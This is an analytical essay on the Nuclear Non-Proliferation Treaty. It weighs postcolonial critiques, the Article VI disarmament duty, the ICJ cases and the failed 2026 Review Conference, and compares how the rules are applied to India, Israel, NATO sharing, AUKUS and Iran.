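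The dispute between the bargain and collusion explanations also affects how far consent can justify the treaty. Consent is a good reason to hold states to an unequal rule if they joined freely. It counts for less if they signed under the "intense" pressure that French diplomats described, and defenders then have to rely on the treaty's benefits alone. The record suggests that some states joined more freely than others. Sweden appears to have joined freely, while South Korea's consent owed a good deal to its dependence on American troops and fuel.

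Postcolonial critics object to the language Western governments and experts use to defend the inequality. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had studied American weapons scientists, calls it "nuclear orientalism" in *Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination* (1999). He examines four common claims about developing countries: that they are too poor to afford the bomb, that deterrence between them would be unstable, that they lack the technical skill to keep weapons safe, and that their governments are too immature to be trusted. He then applies each claim to the established nuclear powers. The United States also has poverty, has lost bombs in accidents and has come close to nuclear war, so if such failings disqualify India, they should disqualify the United States as well.

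Gusterson assumes that a rule is unjustified if it rests on a standard that its makers do not apply to themselves. He does not conclude that every country should have the bomb. He allows that one can be consistent by renouncing nuclear weapons for everyone, by accepting more nuclear-armed countries, or by saying frankly that the strong want to keep their advantage. He rejects the pretence that differences in rationality or competence determine which countries may have the weapons.

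The best reply is that the case for non-proliferation does not depend on any of the four claims. Nye's argument is about the number of nuclear states and would apply as much to a new arsenal in Sweden as to one in India. The history partly supports this reply. West Germany worried the treaty's Soviet drafters most, Sweden, Australia and Japan were on McNamara's list, and the rule began partly as a restraint on rich Western countries. But an argument about numbers explains only why no more states should acquire nuclear weapons, not why these five should be the ones that have them. Officials who justify that choice by appealing to the existing powers' responsibility are open to Gusterson's criticism.

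In *Nuclear Desire* (2014), the political theorist Shampa Biswas argues that the non-proliferation regime helps to keep the nuclear hierarchy in place, because it directs attention to the states that might acquire weapons and makes the existing arsenals seem normal. The regime also treats the bomb as the privilege of a few great powers, which adds to the prestige that makes other governments want one. India's desire for recognition in 1998 fits her account. But she doesn't side with the governments that complain of nuclear apartheid either. Uranium mining and weapons testing have harmed poor and indigenous communities in many countries, including some whose leaders speak for the global South, and distributing bombs more equally among states would not help those communities.

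Biswas's argument depends on the claim that the rules do much to sustain the demand for nuclear weapons. A defender of the rules can answer that states have usually had other reasons for wanting these weapons. India feared China and Pakistan feared India, and both would have done so without any treaty. Loosening the rules before the nuclear powers disarm could therefore produce more arsenals without making the existing ones less prestigious, and the communities she writes about would face more mining and more testing.

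## Have the nuclear-weapon states kept their side of the bargain?

Whether the five nuclear-weapon states have kept their promise depends on how one reads Article VI. Some lawyers read it as requiring the five only to negotiate in good faith, even if the talks fail. Others read it as requiring them to achieve nuclear disarmament through negotiation.

The wording better supports a duty of effort, since the parties undertake only to "pursue negotiations" and the superpowers had refused anything more specific. The case for a duty of result rests on the words "in good faith", since a government that talks for decades without ever intending to give up its weapons is hardly negotiating about disarmament.

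### Two attempts to get a ruling

In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. On 8 July 1996 the court found that their threat or use would generally be unlawful, but said it could not determine whether this was true when a state's survival was at stake.

All fourteen judges also agreed, on a point the Assembly had not raised, that states must both pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament and bring them to a conclusion. The headnote to the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) lists an obligation to negotiate in good faith and "to achieve" disarmament. Campaigners have relied on this ever since. Reaching Critical Will's *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion* presents it as a duty on every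 nuclear-armed state to achieve disarmament.

The opinion is the best legal authority for a duty of result, but it is advisory and binds no government. The judges also set no deadline, so a nuclear-weapon state can accept that it must eventually disarm and say that it is still working towards that. In practice, the test is therefore much the same under either reading, which is whether a government is seriously negotiating.

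The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, sought a binding judgment. It sued Britain on 24 April 2014, according to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016). It also sued the other eight nuclear-armed states, but only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance. The case against Britain relied on Article VI. India and Pakistan had never joined the treaty, so the Marshall Islands argued that customary international law imposed the same duty on them. It asked the court to declare all three in breach and order them to comply within a year, according to ILA Reporter's *Nuclear Disarmament Reappears at the International Court of Justice* (2017).

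On 5 October 2016 the International Court of Justice dismissed all three cases without considering what Britain, India or Pakistan had done about disarmament. The court can hear a case only if the two governments are already in dispute when one of them files it. The Marshall Islands pointed to statements it had made at international meetings, but the court held that these did not establish a legal dispute with any of the three. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it, according to the court's *The Court upholds the first preliminary objection to jurisdiction* (2016). The vote was nine to seven in the Indian and Pakistani cases, according to *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*, a note by the law firm Fietta. One judge argued in a dissenting opinion that the evidence did show a dispute was developing,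 and that a dispute can fully form during the proceedings.

A later claimant could in principle have complained formally to Britain before suing. The British government prevented this in February 2017 by refusing to answer cases about nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also accepted the court's jurisdiction. No court has decided whether any of the five has broken Article VI, so the treaty's members have had to argue about it among themselves.

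### The promises of 1995, 2000 and 2010

The members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995 as part of a package. One decision strengthened the five-yearly reviews. Another set out principles and objectives, including a comprehensive test ban by 1996, early talks on a treaty to end production of fissile material (plutonium and highly enriched uranium) for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to cut arsenals. A resolution on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons helped win over the Arab states. Mukhatzhanova (2022), in *10th NPT Review Conference*, notes that holding the five nuclear-weapon states to account on disarmament was a central issue in the debate on extension.

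Extending the treaty indefinitely weakened the non-nuclear members' bargaining position. Without renewal votes they had only the Review Conference, which works by consensus, so each of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto criticism of itself. The loss was limited because the non-nuclear members also rely on the treaty to restrain one another and could hardly have threatened to let it lapse. But they could have threatened to extend it only for a short period. They gave up that threat permanently in return for political commitments that no court enforces.

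In 2000 the Review Conference agreed on thirteen practical steps towards disarmament. The best known is an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals. Four years later the members could not even agree that the 2000 outcome should frame the next review. Their preparatory meeting ended in disarray (Johnson, 2004, *Report on the 2004 NPT PrepCom*), and the 2005 conference also failed.

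The 2010 conference adopted a plan of 64 actions, 22 of them on disarmament. It was the last Review Conference to agree on a substantive document. Many of the promises in these three packages have no numerical target or deadline, so nobody can prove that a government has broken them, though a few are easier to check.

| Promise | When made | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finish negotiating a comprehensive test-ban treaty by 1996 | 1995 | Kept: it opened for signature in September 1996 |
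| Bring that treaty into force | 2000, 2010 | Not kept: nine states whose ratification it needs are still missing, including the United States, China and Russia |
| Hold no nuclear test explosions in the meantime | 2000 | Kept as far as anyone has shown publicly, though the United States accuses China of a test in 2020 |
| Conclude a treaty within five years to end production of fissile material for weapons | 2000 | Not kept: the talks are stalled |
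| Bring the US–Russian treaty START II into force and preserve the treaty limiting missile defences | 2000 | Not kept: the United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002 and START II never took effect |
| Bring New START, its successor, into force | 2010 | Kept: February 2011 |

The five share the blame for the failures with other states. India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Egypt and Iran are also holding up the test-ban treaty. A handful of states have blocked the fissile material talks since the mid-1990s, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*. Even so, Mukhatzhanova judges that the nuclear-weapon states have failed to carry out most of the disarmament steps agreed at past conferences.

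### The case for the five

The best evidence in the nuclear-weapon states' favour is the fall in the number of warheads. The world had about 70,000 in 1986 and 12,187 in January 2026, a cut of more than 80 per cent. The American government reports that its military stockpile fell from 22,217 warheads in 1989 to 3,748 in 2023. France scrapped its land-based missiles and closed its test site, and Britain gave up all its nuclear weapons except those on submarines.

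It is less clear that the cuts were made because of Article VI. Most resulted from the end of the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow had far more weapons than either could use and might have made the cuts without a non-proliferation treaty. The cuts also do little to answer the complaint today, because the number of warheads available for use is rising again, according to SIPRI's latest count.

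The five also argue that disarmament depends on security conditions. At the 2026 conference, France and Russia objected that calls for urgent action would "disconnect disarmament efforts from the strategic context". This argument has some support in the treaty's preamble, which refers to easing international tension and strengthening trust in order to make disarmament easier. NATO governments add that rapid American disarmament could lead allies that rely on American protection to build their own nuclear weapons.

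The Arms Control Association, an American group that favours disarmament, replies that a plain reading of Article VI does not let the five wait for a friendlier world. Many non-aligned governments agree, and point out that they gave up nuclear weapons without waiting to feel safe. The treaty's text favours their argument. A preamble can help to interpret a duty but does not suspend it, and the duty is to negotiate, which governments can do while they distrust each other. The Soviet Union and the United States agreed their first limits on strategic weapons in 1972, during the Vietnam War. The five also create much of the insecurity they cite as a reason to wait. Still, the argument about security conditions is a fair answer to anyone who demands abolition by a fixed date.

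The United States went further in 2026. It argued that the treaty is primarily about non-proliferation and disputed readings that put disarmament at its centre, according to the European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* (2026). If that is right, the unarmed states have much less to complain about, but it is hard to reconcile with Article VI or with the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010, which American governments accepted. Canada, an American ally, rejected the American view and asked the nuclear-weapon states to "honour their word", as Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, reports. (Rauf, a former IAEA official and a delegate at many of these conferences, is a severe critic of all five.)

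### The case against them

All five nuclear-weapon states are renewing their nuclear forces. Rauf lists a multitrillion-dollar American programme to replace missiles, submarines and bombers, a higher British ceiling on warheads, a new French cruise missile and new kinds of Russian delivery system. Replacing an old submarine does not by itself break a promise to negotiate, but it is harder to believe that governments expect to give up their nuclear weapons when they are buying new ones meant to last for decades. A larger arsenal is also hard to reconcile with a duty to end the arms race "at an early date".

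China has expanded fastest. SIPRI put its stock at about 320 warheads in January 2020 and 620 in January 2026. Chinese officials say that China would never use nuclear weapons first and that the countries with the largest arsenals have a "special and primary" responsibility to disarm. They are partly right, since the United States and Russia own about 86 per cent of the world's warheads. But China has still moved away from disarmament by nearly doubling its own arsenal.

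New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections and data exchanges. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the two governments never negotiated a replacement. Kimball (2026) points out in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that their arsenals now have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972. Russia has proposed that both sides respect the old limits for another year, and at the Review Conference Russia and China were still urging the United States to accept.

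The ban on testing is also in doubt. Russia withdrew its ratification of the test-ban treaty in 2023. The United States accuses China of a secret test in 2020, which China denies. President Trump has threatened to resume American tests. France, Britain and the United States have since proposed talks on ways to detect tests of any size. Such monitoring could help settle the accusations, but only if China and Russia take part.

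Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, finds that no nuclear-armed states are holding talks on limiting or reducing their arsenals, and concludes that none of the five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to comply with Article VI. Each of the five can blame someone else. The American government has proposed talks among all five, and China says it has no interest in them. No government can negotiate alone, so one whose serious offers are refused has a partial excuse. But the American offer covers transparency, risk reduction and testing, not cuts in weapons. Washington and Moscow had a good case that they were meeting the duty of effort from the late 1980s until about 2011, while they were negotiating and carrying out reductions. It is hard to see how any of the five meets even that lower standard now.

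### The drafts of 2026

At the Review Conference in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, the five had a chance to commit themselves to talks. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, Vietnam's ambassador to the UN, released a first draft of the outcome document on 6 May. This was unusually early, as the first draft in 2022 had appeared only in the last week. *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy, 2026) describes how delegations responded with conflicting amendments. Viet issued revisions on 13 and 17 May. On 18 May he asked for comments paragraph by paragraph, and after two full sessions the delegates had not finished the preamble. He then moved the negotiations behind closed doors.

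The next draft, which Viet circulated on 21 May, cut the operative paragraphs from 93 to 45, according to *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026). The last draft came out at midnight, as the final day began. Many of the deletions concerned what the five nuclear-weapon states would do about their own weapons.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final draft |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament talks | Urged early action and noted a lack of progress in good-faith negotiations | Called for "constructive dialogue" that could help future arms control discussions |
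| New START | Asked the United States and Russia to keep to its limits voluntarily | No mention |
| First use | Called on states to adopt policies of no first use | No mention |
| Preventing accidental war | Listed measures such as the lowest feasible alert levels and agreements to exchange data | Asked the five to explore voluntary measures |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Called for it to continue at all times | No mention |
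| National reports by the five | A session for each of the five at Review Conferences, with questions collected in advance | Private sessions, in the next review cycle only |
| Test-ban treaty | Supported it | Supported it, despite American opposition |

The passage on disarmament talks asked for less than Article VI of the treaty, which already calls for negotiations. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) makes this point by comparing the two texts. Mexico objected that calls for dialogue among nuclear-armed states are not disarmament measures.

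*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments. Flatoff and Kimball both work for the Arms Control Association, and much of the bargaining was private, but Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) gives a similar account. The five disagreed about some of what they removed. China favours no first use, which the United States and Russia oppose. Russia and China wanted to keep New START's limits, while the American delegation said the two-way framework was out of date. These differences did not matter under the consensus rule, because each of the five could object to whatever would restrict it most, and Viet then had to drop or weaken all of those passages to keep their support.

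Non-nuclear members had one clear success, on testing. Most of them insisted on keeping a passage that called on the nuclear-weapon states to ratify the test-ban treaty and refrain from tests, and the American delegation failed to get it removed. Russia objected that a related phrase, "the norm against nuclear testing", was too abstract, and got its way.

States had still not agreed on one paragraph when the final day began. After a general passage on compliance with safeguards, it emphasised that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." This added almost nothing to Iran's obligations under Article II, but it named only Iran. The United States insisted on this wording. Iran rejected it, and objected that the text had dropped an earlier draft's mention of the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

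Viet could still have put the draft to the conference. According to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), that would have forced either Iran or the United States, depending on the wording, to block it publicly. Viet did not submit a text. He told reporters that he had seen there was no consensus, so no state had blocked one, and that he wanted to remain neutral. Rauf writes that the idea of not submitting a text reportedly came from China. The American representative then suggested adopting the passages on the review process separately. Japan agreed, but Russia and China did not, and the conference ended without adopting anything substantive. The American delegate said his government would have joined a consensus on the final draft, but this was a small concession because the draft asked little of the United States.

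### Why three conferences in a row failed

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that the 2015, 2022 and 2026 conferences each deadlocked over one regional issue, and that such meetings should not focus on regional issues. Many disarmament advocates instead blame the five nuclear-weapon states' refusal to disarm. If that were the immediate cause, we would expect the conferences to have failed because states without nuclear weapons were holding out for stronger promises.

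No state blocked the final document of the 2015, 2022 or 2026 NPT review conference because its disarmament language was too weak. In 2015, the unresolved issues on the day before the conference closed were the Middle East and safeguards, according to Rauf (2015). The United States then blocked the document over a proposed conference on a Middle East zone. In 2022, only Russia refused, because the text mentioned Ukrainian nuclear plants, including the one its forces occupied. In 2026, the United States and Iran could not agree on the paragraph about Iran. Iran accused the Western nuclear powers of violating their disarmament obligations, but did not make its agreement depend on stronger disarmament language.

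The non-nuclear members had meanwhile given way on disarmament. In 2015 some of the five nuclear-weapon states and nearly 30 of their allies rejected every proposal to speed it up, SIPRI reported. In 2022 the five turned down specific, time-bound commitments behind closed doors, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Outcome Highlights Deficit in Disarmament Diplomacy, Divisions Between Nuclear Rivals*. LCNP (2022), an American lawyers' group, notes that an early draft that year included a pledge by all five to hold a dialogue on a shared arms control framework, but the pledge was dropped before the final version. The only disarmament commitment left with a date was that the United States and Russia would pursue a successor to New START before it expired in 2026. Every state except Russia was prepared to accept that text. Had they adopted it, the two governments would by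 now have broken that commitment too.

Regional disputes are therefore a better explanation than resistance to disarmament for why there was no document. But they are not a complete explanation, because earlier conferences succeeded despite them. According to Chatham House, members reached consensus in 1985 even though Cold War arsenals were near their peak and Israel had bombed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq. Acheson (2010) recounts in *Thinking beyond the NPT review process* that in 2010 Iran's delegation spent a tense morning waiting for instructions and then let the document through. The United States and Russia had signed New START the month before that conference opened, and the document contained 64 actions. Blocking it would have destroyed something other members valued.

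Blocking the final draft in 2026 would have destroyed much less. Elbahtimy found widespread indifference to it among states that usually support the treaty. A president can put pressure on a lone objector by calling for a decision, but this works best when the other members badly want the text. By removing most of what the non-nuclear members wanted, the five nuclear-weapon states probably made it easier for any one government to let the conference fail over a quarrel of its own. This is an inference, and a draft that kept more of those demands might well have failed too, since the United States had been at war with Iran only weeks before. Disarmament disputes have also caused failures directly, as in 1980 and 1990, when the conferences broke down largely over a test ban.

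Non-nuclear members have more success where a majority can decide. In October 2026 the General Assembly's disarmament committee passed a Japan-led resolution calling on the nuclear-weapon states to "fully implement their obligations" to negotiate. Jiji Press (2026) reports a vote of 150 to 7, with 25 abstentions. China and Russia voted against it, and the United States and France abstained. Such resolutions are not binding, and the committee has passed a similar one every year for 33 years.

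## Are the rules applied alike to allies and adversaries?

Governments usually decide how the rules apply to a particular country in bodies smaller than the Review Conference, chiefly a group of nuclear exporters, the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors and the Security Council. Critics say these bodies are lenient toward friends of powerful states. The table compares the cases they cite most often, using the same questions for each.

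| Case | Rule | Exception or penalty | Stated reason | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Exporters sell nuclear goods to states other than the five only if all their nuclear material is under safeguards | Exempt since September 2008 | Good export record and new commitments | A state outside the NPT got what members had to give up the bomb to get |
| Israel | No NPT duty; a 1995 resolution calls on every Middle Eastern state to join | No penalty | Regional peace must come first | Arab states accepted the treaty's extension and never got the zone |
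| NATO hosts | No state may hand over nuclear weapons, or control of them | American bombs stay on their bases | The United States keeps custody in peacetime | Host crews would drop the bombs in a war |
| Australia | Safeguards on all material in peaceful use | May take submarine fuel out of inspection | Its safeguards agreement allows this for naval reactors | Weapons-grade uranium leaves the inspectors' sight |
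| Iran | Declare all nuclear material and let inspectors check it | Non-compliance findings, sanctions, referral to the Security Council | Undeclared material and refused access | Two armed states bombed an unarmed member and paid no penalty |

### India's exemption from the trade rules

India's use of a Canadian reactor for its 1974 nuclear test made exporters fear that other buyers would also misuse civilian supplies. In 1975, seven exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on common conditions of sale. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. The members decide by consensus and follow guidelines that are not legally binding.

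The early guidelines required inspection only of the exported items, so a buyer could run an imported reactor under safeguards and a weapons programme alongside it. In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret programme, the group tightened the condition. Apart from the five nuclear-weapon states, buyers of reactors and fuel now had to have comprehensive safeguards, which cover all of a state's nuclear material. This shut out India, Israel and Pakistan, which could not accept such inspections without exposing their weapons programmes. NPT members endorsed the condition in 1995, when they extended the treaty indefinitely, and added that buyers should have made a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

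President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed in July 2005 to reopen nuclear trade. American officials argued that India had not passed its technology to others, needed electricity, and would be better partly inspected than hardly inspected at all. They also wanted India as a partner against a rising China. On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group waived the comprehensive safeguards condition for India, which had made these commitments:

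- to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and put the civilian ones under permanent safeguards
- to sign an Additional Protocol for the civilian side
- to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests
- to refrain from selling enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that lack it
- to support a treaty ending the production of fissile material for weapons
- to match the group's export controls.

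India chose which plants to call civilian, and it listed 14 of the 22 power reactors it then had or was building. It accepted no limit on making plutonium for bombs. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand wanted trade to stop automatically if India conducted another nuclear test, but they settled for a provision that members would consult.

NPT members objected to the waiver because it gave India better terms than members such as Brazil. To buy a foreign reactor, Brazil has to renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspection of all its nuclear material. India can buy the same reactor, keep its weapons and exclude eight reactors from inspection. The waiver also contradicted what NPT members had agreed in 1995, even though the exporters who granted it were members.

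Critics also feared that imported fuel would free India's scarce domestic uranium for weapons. India had an estimated 60 to 70 warheads in 2008 and has 190 now. But Pakistan's arsenal has grown at much the same pace without an exemption, so the rivalry between the two countries probably explains more of India's increase than the imported fuel does.

Pakistan asked for similar terms and did not get them. There was a good reason to treat the two countries differently, because Pakistan's best-known nuclear scientist, A. Q. Khan, had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But China too has bent the trade rules for a friendly country, by continuing to build reactors in Pakistan. It says an agreement made before it joined the group in 2004 covers them. The United States has rejected that argument for the later reactors.

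India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016, with American support. At a meeting in Seoul that June, China insisted that members must belong to the NPT, or at least that the group should first agree on one standard for all states outside the treaty. Several smaller members also wanted to agree on criteria before considering candidates. The bid has been stalled since. India can already buy what it needs, so membership would mainly bring status and a say in the group's rules. It would also let India veto Pakistan's application.

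### Israel and the zone promised in 1995

Arab governments went to the 1995 conference unwilling to make the NPT permanent while Israel stayed outside it. The United States, Britain and Russia won them over by sponsoring a resolution on the Middle East. It calls on every state in the region to join the treaty and accept full safeguards, and on all NPT members, especially the nuclear-weapon states, to help establish a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The resolution does not name Israel, but by early 1997 the three Arab states then outside the treaty, Djibouti, Oman and the United Arab Emirates, had all joined, and Israel was the only state in the region that had not.

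The 2000 Review Conference named Israel and described the 1995 Middle East resolution as part of the basis on which members had extended the treaty without a vote. Arab diplomats therefore say they are still owed what they were promised for agreeing to the extension. They permanently gave up their votes on renewal, and thirty-one years later the zone that the resolution called for does not exist.

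Attempts to start talks on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction have mostly failed. In 2010 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to hold a regional conference in 2012, but in November 2012 the United States announced that it would not take place. The 2015 Review Conference collapsed over a new proposal. Arab states then turned to the General Assembly, which voted in 2018 to convene a yearly conference on the zone. It has met since November 2019 without Israel or the United States. Flatoff and Kimball report that some delegations at the 2026 Review Conference cited the war with Iran as a reason to hurry.

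Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. It says that a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons can come only after its neighbours recognise it and make peace. It also argues that their signatures offer little reassurance, pointing out that the IAEA has found Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran in breach of their safeguards agreements while they were members of the NPT. Arab governments reply that a zone could help build trust, and that waiting for full peace would mean waiting indefinitely.

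The Arab complaint is stronger against the resolution's sponsors than against Israel, which promised nothing in 1995. The sponsors could not deliver Israel's signature, and the treaty's extension did not legally depend on it, but they owed a serious effort to obtain it. The United States has done rather little to press Israel since 1969, when President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding that Washington would tolerate an Israeli bomb if Israel kept quiet about it. In 2010 American diplomats helped defeat an Arab resolution on Israel's nuclear capabilities at the IAEA's General Conference, by 51 votes to 46. Israel enjoys diplomatic protection, but it has no trade exemption like India's and cannot import power reactors.

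### American bombs on allied bases

American soldiers guard the nuclear bombs stored in Germany and other NATO countries, and the United States keeps the codes that arm them. In a war, the US president could release bombs to allied crews, who regularly practise dropping them.

The American argument that stationing nuclear weapons on allied territory complies with Articles I and II dates from the treaty's negotiation. In 1967 US officials gave their allies written answers to questions about the draft. They said the treaty did not deal with such stationing, because it involved no transfer of weapons or control until a decision to go to war, "at which time the treaty would no longer be controlling". American diplomats showed this reading to the Soviet negotiators, who did not contest it. The administration published it when it sent the treaty to the Senate in 1968, so governments that joined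 later could have known about it.

Opponents, many of them non-aligned states, point out that Articles I and II of the treaty ban the transfer and receipt of nuclear weapons "directly or indirectly" and make no exception for war. In 1985 the Review Conference agreed that the aim was to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons "under any circumstances". Opponents also argue that it would be odd for a treaty meant to reduce the danger of nuclear war to lapse when a war began.

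The American position is fairly strong for peacetime, when the host countries have no control over the weapons. For wartime, it relies on a private understanding between the superpowers that most signatories had no part in. According to Flatoff and Kimball, several Western European governments worked hard at the 2026 conference to defend nuclear sharing as compatible with the letter of the treaty.

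Russia complained for years about NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangement. In 2023 it announced it would station nuclear weapons in Belarus, and President Putin said he was only doing what the Americans had long done. Both sides now use the same reading of Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the law has not favoured one alliance over the other.

### Submarine fuel for Australia

Under the AUKUS partnership, announced in September 2021, the United States and Britain will help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines with conventional weapons. British and American naval reactors run on weapons-grade uranium, so Australia will hold material that could in principle be used in bombs.

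The NPT does not ban submarine reactors, which are military but are not weapons. Governments drafting the model safeguards agreement in the early 1970s knew that some non-nuclear countries, including Italy, wanted to keep this option. Paragraph 14 of the model lets a state take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military use that the treaty does not forbid. The state must first tell the IAEA and agree on an arrangement with it. It must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The agency has no right to approve the military activity or see classified details. No state has yet used the provision, though Brazil, which is building a nuclear submarine, is discussing an arrangement with the agency.

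Australia argues that its plan fits the text and leaves little opportunity to divert uranium to weapons. The reactors will arrive as sealed units that need no refuelling, and Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel for them. China objects that no nuclear-weapon state has ever given tonnes of weapons-grade uranium to a state without nuclear weapons. It argues that the drafters did not have such a transfer in mind and that all the IAEA's members should decide on it. Indonesia, which is not hostile to Australia, has also warned about the precedent.

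The treaty's text supports Australia's position. Article I bans the transfer of nuclear weapons and explosive devices, not naval fuel, and paragraph 14 does not restrict where the material comes from. China's worry about precedent is more serious. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it intended to build naval reactors. If it tried to take highly enriched uranium out of safeguards for that purpose, Western governments would certainly resist, and they would have to explain why only Australia could safely use a provision open to all members. They could fairly point to Australia's record, but a good record is not enough to obtain a submarine, because the United States and Britain decide whom to supply and have chosen allies. In late 2025 President Trump approved a plan by South Korea, another ally, to acquire nuclear-powered submarines.

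### Iran's breaches and the attacks

The IAEA Board first found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, after Iran had hidden enrichment work for many years, and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The council ordered Iran to stop enriching and imposed sanctions. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent and accepted closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. IAEA inspectors repeatedly confirmed Iran's compliance with the limits, but the United States left the agreement in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and reached 60 per cent in April 2021. Bombs normally use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, and enriching to 60 per cent takes most of the work needed to reach that level.

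The NPT sets no ceiling on enrichment, so Iran's enrichment of uranium to 60 per cent did not in itself breach the treaty. The latest finding of non-compliance concerns uranium traces at places Iran had never declared. The main source for events up to June 2026 is the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report by its director general, Rafael Grossi. JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* gives the Board's vote of November 2025. The IAEA gives the June 2026 count in a footnote to the resolution. The September figures come from diplomats, as reported in The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

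| Date | Event | Board vote (for–against–abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Board finds Iran in non-compliance over undeclared material and activities | 19–3–11 |
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel attacks Iranian nuclear sites; the United States bombs three on 22 June | |
| 2 July 2025 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA | |
| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on how to resume inspections | |
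| 20 November 2025 | Board demands information on Iran's uranium; Iran cancels the Cairo agreement | 19–3–12 |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again, hitting some nuclear sites | |
| 10 June 2026 | Board restates the finding of non-compliance | 21–3–10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Board reports Iran to the Security Council and the General Assembly | 23–3–8 |

Russia, China and Niger cast the three votes against in September. The Board's membership changes once a year, after the September meeting, so the same 35 governments could vote in November, June and September. Over those ten months, a net four of them switched from abstaining to voting yes. The resolution's co-sponsors included many American allies, but also Chile and Peru, which have no American nuclear guarantee. American lobbying may have changed some votes, but the United States had presumably lobbied in November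 too, and by September Iran had been refusing access for longer.

The referral adds no sanctions by itself (IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026), and Russia and China can veto new ones. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" (AFP, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026). Britain, France and Germany used a clause of the 2015 agreement to restore older UN sanctions in September 2025, but Iran, Russia and China say the move had no legal effect.

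Nobody outside Iran can say for certain where its enriched uranium is. The IAEA estimates that in June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kg of it, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 per cent. The Straits Times reports that, by the agency's yardstick, the 60 per cent material would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further, and the agency believes that more than 200 kg of it remains at one site. Inspectors have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025. The agency expressed growing concern about that plant in a confidential report of 13 November, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

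In the same report, the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. It lacked the evidence to do so. The agency has not found that Iran is building a bomb, and in October Grossi said he saw no sign of Iran repairing its damaged plants, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

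When the Board met again on 19 November, Grossi said that inspectors had spent the previous quarter at only one place, the Bushehr power station. Murphy (2026) writes in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Four days earlier, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, had said that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

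### Did Iran break the rules, or did the attacks make them impossible to keep?

On the day of the referral, Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, said that Iran had not suspended its obligations but could not perform them while other states were bombing it (Najafi, 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). He cited two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that let a state suspend a treaty when performance becomes impossible or circumstances change fundamentally. He noted that the agency had withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons. He also argued that a finding of non-compliance requires evidence of a breach, and that the agency had never reported the diversion of "one gram" of material.

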